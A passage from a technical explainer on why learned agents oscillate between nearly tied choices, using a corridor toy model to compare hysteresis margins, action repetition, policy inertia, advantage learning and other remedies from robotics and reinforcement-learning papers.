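| One square nearer the left end | 0.018 | 0.027 |
| Two squares nearer | 0.018 | 0.045 |
| 5 steps from the left end | 0.019 | 0.100 |
| 1 step from the left end | 0.020 | 0.172 |

Suppose the agent scores the two routes instead of the two steps, with the same Gaussian errors as before, redrawn at every step. It heads the wrong way 26% of the time on the middle squares, 3% of the time one square further out, and almost never beyond that. It reaches an end in 10.4 steps on average, compared with 12.4 when it scores steps.

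If the errors are fixed, the agent can still loop between a and b, where the two gaps are equal. An agent that picks an end at the start and never reconsiders cannot loop. Starting from a, it picks the further end 26% of the time and so loses 0.0024 on average, whereas an agent that loops loses 0.904. But never reconsidering is a bad rule if the world can change, so most practical methods let the agent reconsider in some circumstances.

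### A margin for switching

Hysteresis keeps the current choice until another option is better by a set margin. For example, a thermostat with hysteresis might turn the heating on below 19 degrees and off above 21, so the heating doesn't switch on and off repeatedly around 20.

Zentner, Julian and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Exploiting Geometry and Time for Fast Off-Distribution Adaptation*, give a clear version for learned policies. Their simulated car had several policies, each trained to drive to a different point, and had to combine them to reach a new one. At each step, a network gave every policy a weight W. The car kept its current policy h as long as

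W(h) + m > W(k) for every other policy k,

where m is the margin. Otherwise it switched to the policy with the highest weight. With larger margins, the car switched less often, and its success rate did not visibly fall.

Zentner and colleagues do not say how large the margin should be for a given amount of noise, but we can work it out from the 2ε argument. If no score is off by more than ε, an agent with a margin above 2ε switches only to options that are truly better, so it cannot switch back unless the true values change. With a smaller margin, errors can make it switch back and forth.

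The drawback of a switching margin m is that the agent may stay with an option that is worse by as much as m + 2ε, where ε is the largest error in its value estimates. With errors of up to 0.005 in the corridor, the margin should be just over 0.01, and the agent may then accept a route worth about 0.02 less than the best one.

This limit holds only if the agent compares whole routes. Suppose it applies the same margin to the scores of single steps and is heading right, five steps from the left end. Stepping left is better by 0.019, but errors can shrink the apparent lead to 0.009, which is below the margin. The same can happen on every square up to the middle, so the agent may walk 16 steps to the right end instead of 5 to the left. It would then lose 0.10, five times the limit.

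*AnyGoal* (James, Fernando and colleagues, 2026) uses a ratio instead of a fixed margin. Its robots search simulated homes by heading for "frontiers", the edges of the area they have explored. A vision-language model and a map together give each frontier a score between 0 and 1. Early prototypes oscillated between nearly tied frontiers when the model's scores fluctuated. The researchers therefore made each robot keep its frontier until another scored at least 1.5 times as high.

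A ratio rule requires a larger gap between scores when scores are high. With a factor of 1.5, a frontier that scores 0.15 can replace one that scores 0.1, but no frontier can replace one that scores above 0.67 until that score falls. In the corridor, the same factor would prevent all switching, because neither end is ever worth more than 1.21 times the other. James and colleagues' main comparisons vary the number of robots and the vision system, so they don't show how much the ratio rule helped.

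Heydari Shahna, Mustalahti and Mattila (2026), in *Robust Vision-based Goal-Reaching Control for Mobile Robots Using a Hierarchical Learning Framework*, did measure the effect of a related rule. Their planner steers a 6,000 kg robot towards a goal using a table of learned scores. What they call hysteresis is a dead zone. When the robot points within 0.6 degrees of the goal and is barely turning, the rule stops it from starting a new turn. A second rule, "zero-lock", stops the robot from rotating when it is close to the goal and nearly facing it. They tested one table of scores in simulation with and without these rules:

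| Rules in use | Heading reversals per run | Success | Actions changed by the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1.30 | 95.2% | 0% |
| Hysteresis | 1.00 | 96.0% | 1.6% |
| Zero-lock | 0.85 | 96.4% | 1.1% |
| Both | 0.60 | 97.0% | 2.5% |

Changing one action in 40 cut reversals by more than half. The benefit for success is less certain. When the researchers retrained the planner without hysteresis, the success rate fell from 97.0% to 95.8%, but it varied by a similar amount between training runs. The robot had only one goal at a time, so these results concern small steering corrections and provide little evidence about choosing between two targets.

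### Why the tie moves but the loop stops

Hysteresis does not remove the near-tie. It moves it to a place that depends on what the agent is already doing.

With a margin of 0.02 between routes in the corridor, an agent with exact scores keeps going the way it was already heading on both a and b. If it was heading left, it turns round only if something pushes it to square c, just right of b, where the right end is worth 0.027 more. If it was heading right, it turns round only if something pushes it to the left of a.

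When the agent is heading left, small errors on square c can now decide whether it turns. The right end's lead there is only 0.007 above the margin, so errors of 0.0036 in each score are enough. After turning, the agent would turn back on c only if the left end, which is worth 0.027 less, appeared to be worth 0.02 more. That would take errors of about 0.024 in each score. So a small error can still determine which end the agent reaches, but it can't keep reversing the choice.

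The overlapping regions that de Priester and colleagues built for their circle and vehicle examples work the same way. The original tie remains at the agent's first choice, because there is no earlier choice to support it, but the tie does almost no harm there. Lamport's principle also still applies to a physical agent, because deciding whether a rival option has passed the margin is a discrete decision.

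### Deciding less often

An agent can also commit without comparing anything, by holding each choice for several steps.

Suppose the corridor agent holds each choice for five steps. If it goes right from a, it next decides on a square six steps from the right end. Going right again is worth 0.941 there. Going left would take it back to a, so that choice is worth only 0.860. The gap is 0.081, nine times the gap on a. The agent could get stuck in a loop between these two squares only if the errors at the second one exceeded 0.04.

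In *TempoRL*, Biedenkapp, Rajan and colleagues (2021) let the agent learn how long to hold each action as well as which one to take. Their agents learned successful policies up to ten times faster than ordinary Q-learning, but this does not show how often the finished agents flipped.

Chen, Tang and colleagues (2021) had less success with repetition in *Addressing Action Oscillations through Learning Policy Inertia*. They let agents in simulated traffic choose both an action and whether to repeat it 1, 2, 4 or 8 times. The agents changed action less often, but performed worse than the researchers' own method after the same amount of simulated driving. Chen and colleagues attribute the worse performance to slower learning, because an agent that repeats its actions makes fewer decisions to learn from. Offering four durations for every action also gives the agent four times as many options to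 evaluate.

An agent can perform worse if it commits to an option for too short or too long a time. Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Wandering*, tested a simulated robot that picks a frontier and heads for it for a fixed number of steps before choosing again. On one set of navigation tasks, the success rate peaked at 71.7% with two steps between choices, and path efficiency peaked with three. On another set, both peaked with three. Results declined with longer intervals. Lyu and colleagues attribute this pattern to jitter at short intervals and over-commitment at long ones, although they measured success and path efficiency, not jitter itself.

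The right number of steps depends on how far each step goes. In Lyu and colleagues' system, a step covers up to a meter, so three steps cover at most 3 meters. James and colleagues' robots reconsider every 25 steps, but they move only 0.25 meters at a time and some steps are turns, so they cover at most 6.25 meters between decisions.

Lyu and colleagues added two further safeguards. The first lowers a frontier's score if it is close to places the robot has recently visited, by an amount that shrinks with time and distance. In the corridor, a penalty like this would discourage an agent that had just stepped from a to b from returning to a. The second applies when the robot has made no progress in discovering new space for several steps. A language model then reviews its recent moves and suggests what to avoid and what to try.

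Without these language-model reviews, success fell from 71.4% to 66.3%. It fell to 64.9% when the agent used the vision-language model's top choice of frontier instead of the scoring formula. The formula also accounts for distance, so the second drop does not isolate the effect of the penalty on revisiting.

### Planning several moves at once

A robot can also choose a whole sequence of movements at once. *Diffusion Policy* (2023) introduced a widely used method in which a network refines random noise over several rounds into a sequence of actions that fits what the robot sees. According to *Hyper-DP3* (2026), this method avoids averaging good actions, which is a problem for simpler imitation learners, and the repeated refinement helps the actions in a sequence fit together.

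*Crossway Diffusion* (2023) describes a robot that carries out one sequence of actions and then generates the next from the state it has reached, rather than planning the entire task in advance. The robot is therefore committed for the length of one sequence.

The corridor shows why it matters how often the agent draws a new random choice. Suppose it has no preference and tosses a coin for its direction:

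| Steps per coin toss | Average steps to reach an end from square a |
|---|---|
| 1 | 110 |
| 5 | 28 |
| 10 | 17 |
| One toss for the whole journey | 10.5 |

The agent is equally undecided in every row, but it undoes less of its own work when it tosses the coin less often.

A robot trained on sensible demonstrations would do better than these figures suggest, because it would be undecided only near the middle. One sequence might then take it to where the demonstrations all go the same way. But if the sequence ends too early and the robot's previous direction can't be inferred from the new state, the next sequence may follow the other route. For the same reason, an agent with a noisy position sensor has to keep to each decision long enough to leave the area where it is undecided.

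### Penalties and inertia

Another approach is to penalize the agent during training whenever it changes its action. In the corridor, suppose reversing direction incurs a penalty of 0.05 and the agent can observe its last move. If it is heading right on the left-hand side, it will turn back only where the left end is worth at least 0.05 more than the right. The difference is that large three squares to the left of a, but not two squares to the left. So the penalty acts like a margin of 0.05 between whole routes. If the agent can't observe its last move, it can't tell which action would incur the penalty.

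Chen and colleagues tested a penalty of 0.05 for changing actions in two simulated driving tasks. It reduced changes on a two-way road but was counterproductive at an intersection. They suggest that the penalty distorted the intersection task, where rewards were rare, and that the agents settled on a poor solution. A penalty also lowers the reward for necessary changes.

Their own method, the Policy Inertia Controller, changes the policy directly. A second network looks at the current state s and the last action, and outputs a number μ between 0 and 1. The agent then chooses action a with probability

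μ × [1 if a is the last action, otherwise 0] + (1 − μ) × π(a|s),

where π is the original policy. If μ is 0.8 and the original policy is split evenly between left and right, the agent repeats its last action 90% of the time. In the corridor, this would cut the coin-tosser's average journey from 110 steps to about 22.

Because μ depends on the state, the agent can learn when to persist. In one run on the two-way road, the original policy favored a needless move to the right, and a high μ kept the car going straight. Twelve steps later, the policy chose a useful move to the left, and a low μ let the car change lanes.

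Chen and colleagues prove that for any original policy, some choice of μ gives a combined policy that changes action no more often and earns at least as much reward. The guarantee is weak, because setting μ to zero everywhere leaves the policy unchanged and still satisfies it.

Their experiments give better support. Across four driving tasks and four Atari games, with five training runs each, agents trained with the method changed action much less and earned about the same rewards. The reduction was larger in heavier traffic. When the researchers forced μ to stay above a high minimum, the agents changed action even less but performed worse.

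The measure was the share of steps on which the action differed from the previous one. It includes harmless changes, so it does not show how many of the removed changes were between actions that undid each other.

### Training for wider gaps

Bellemare and colleagues proposed training rules meant to make flips less likely by lowering the scores of the worse actions. When an action leaves the agent in the same state, the first rule scores it as if the agent will repeat it instead of switching to the best action. In their cake example, this roughly doubles the gap between the scores, to the value the agent would actually lose by eating cake whenever it is available. The rule would change nothing in the corridor, because every step there takes the agent to a different square.

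A second rule, advantage learning, widens every gap. It calculates an action's new score as

ordinary target − α × (V(s) − Q(s,a)),

where V(s) is the highest current score in the state and α is between 0 and 1. The best action loses nothing, and the others lose a share of the distance by which they already trail. With exact calculations, this divides every true gap by 1 − α. At α = 0.9, the gap on a grows from 0.009 to 0.09. An exact tie stays a tie.

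Whether this prevents flips depends on the kind of error. Suppose each update adds a fresh random error with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each score on a, and the scores elsewhere stay fixed. At α = 0.9 the gap grows tenfold, but the noise grows only 2.3-fold because the errors partly cancel. The chance of preferring the wrong step falls from 26% to about 0.3%. But an error that is the same at every update also grows tenfold. If it was large enough to reverse the ranking under the ordinary rule, the agent will now prefer the wrong step by a wider margin.

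The third rule, persistent advantage learning, favors repeated actions. It scores each action by the higher of its advantage-learning score and the value of repeating that action in the next state. In the corridor at α = 0.9, each direction's score settles at exactly the value of always going that way. The gap between the two scores is 0.027 one square out from the middle and 0.10 five steps from an end, the same as in the comparison of whole routes. The agent still has no memory, so fixed errors can trap it between a and b, where the gap remains 0.009.

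Bellemare and colleagues tested their approach on a simulated bicycle that had to stay upright and reach a goal a kilometer away, making 100 decisions per second. The scores came from a coarse grid. Each cell covered 36 degrees of direction to the goal, but a single step changed that direction by less than a fifth of a degree. Under the ordinary rule, the early policies circled the goal forever, but with a version of the first rule the bicycle soon reached it. Wider gaps helped partly because much of the error came from filling in scores between grid points, after the rule had widened the gaps at those points.

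They also trained DQN agents on 60 Atari games. Advantage learning scored significantly higher than ordinary DQN on 37 games and lower on one. The persistent version scored higher than DQN on 35 games and lower on one, and it scored higher than plain advantage learning on 16 games and lower on six. In a second set of experiments with longer training, both rules had a median improvement over DQN of about 9%.

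These results are scores, not counts of flips. Bellemare and colleagues suggest that wider gaps also reduce overestimation, which could account for part of the gain. Schaul and colleagues found that policy churn dropped under advantage learning, which is more direct evidence that the agents' choices became steadier.

### Making the balance point unstable

The controller in *From Vision to Decision* gives each target an activity level and has no explicit rule for switching. The levels add up to 1, and the robot moves in the average direction of the targets, weighted by level. When two equal targets are far ahead, both levels stay at one half and the robot flies toward the midpoint between them. As it approaches, the angle θ between the targets grows until 1 − cos θ passes the threshold at which the even split becomes unstable.

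In the simplified two-target model, this happens at 124 degrees or more, depending on the settings. The full controller, which works from camera images, split at smaller angles. So did the flies and locusts that Sridhar and colleagues studied, which inspired the design.

After the split, each choice is stable, so a slight advantage for the other target won't necessarily make the robot switch. The activity levels also carry over from one camera image to the next, which helped a real quadrotor stay on course when a target briefly left its 60-degree field of view. In ten runs with two symmetrical targets, the quadrotor flew forward, then turned toward one of them at about the same place each time.

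Waiting to choose lengthens the path. Suppose two targets are 2 meters apart and the robot starts 5 meters back from the point midway between them. Flying straight to one target covers 5.10 meters. Flying down the middle until the targets are 124 degrees apart from the robot's viewpoint, then turning toward one, covers 5.60 meters, about 10% more. The longer route gives the robot a closer look at both targets before it chooses.

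The researchers compared their controller with several others in simulation. A reinforcement-learning agent always reached a target, but when two were about equally far away, it tended to favor one based on their order in its input. This bias does no harm if the targets really are equal, and the agent didn't need a special mechanism to avoid getting stuck.

In another layout, two of the three targets stood close together. The new controller always headed for that pair, while the reinforcement-learning agent split its choices almost evenly between the two targets nearest to the start. The researchers count the preference for the pair as an advantage. It would help a robot that was likely to visit both targets in the pair or that might find one of them missing, but not a robot that needed only the nearest target.

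### What commitment costs

The methods differ in how quickly they let an agent respond to a change. Suppose the reward at the left end of the corridor disappears while the agent is walking towards it, and it notices at once. With hysteresis, the agent turns round immediately, because the right end is now better by far more than the margin. If the agent instead holds each choice for five steps, it takes two more steps the wrong way on average and has to retrace them, adding four steps to its journey. With policy inertia and a constant μ of 0.8, it takes four more wrong steps on average, adding eight. A learned μ could fall when the reward disappears, as it did when the car needed to change lanes.

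The order reverses for small changes. If the right end becomes better by less than the margin, an agent with hysteresis may never switch, while one that decides every five steps will account for the difference at its next decision.

An agent can act decisively and still keep track of the alternatives. *BeliefNav* (Guo, Huang and Zhang, 2026) describes a navigator that follows written directions. In the paper's example, the directions end at a bedroom doorway, and the agent sees a doorway while it is still partway down the hall. If it concludes that it has reached the last instruction, it will mistake this doorway for the correct one and have little reason to turn back.

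BeliefNav moves towards one waypoint at a time, but it keeps probabilities for which instruction it has reached and where it may have left the route. After leaving the correct route, it returned within five actions in 13 of 49 cases, compared with 4 of 53 for a version that backtracked using its history. A difference this large would be unlikely if the two methods were equally good at recovering.

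Tracking progress and possible wrong turns keeps more possibilities open. When Guo and colleagues added this tracking to an otherwise similar system, success on 100 routes rose from 47% to 50%, but path efficiency fell from 31.1% to 29.8%.

Commitment is riskiest when the agent can't reverse it. In James and colleagues' tests, the robots ended a search by declaring that they had found the object. With the best vision system, two robots working together succeeded in 52.4% of searches, and 80% of their failures came from stopping in the wrong place. On average, failed searches ended after 161 of the 500 steps allowed. A robot can turn back from the wrong frontier but can't resume a search it has declared finished, so it should require stronger evidence to stop than to change direction.
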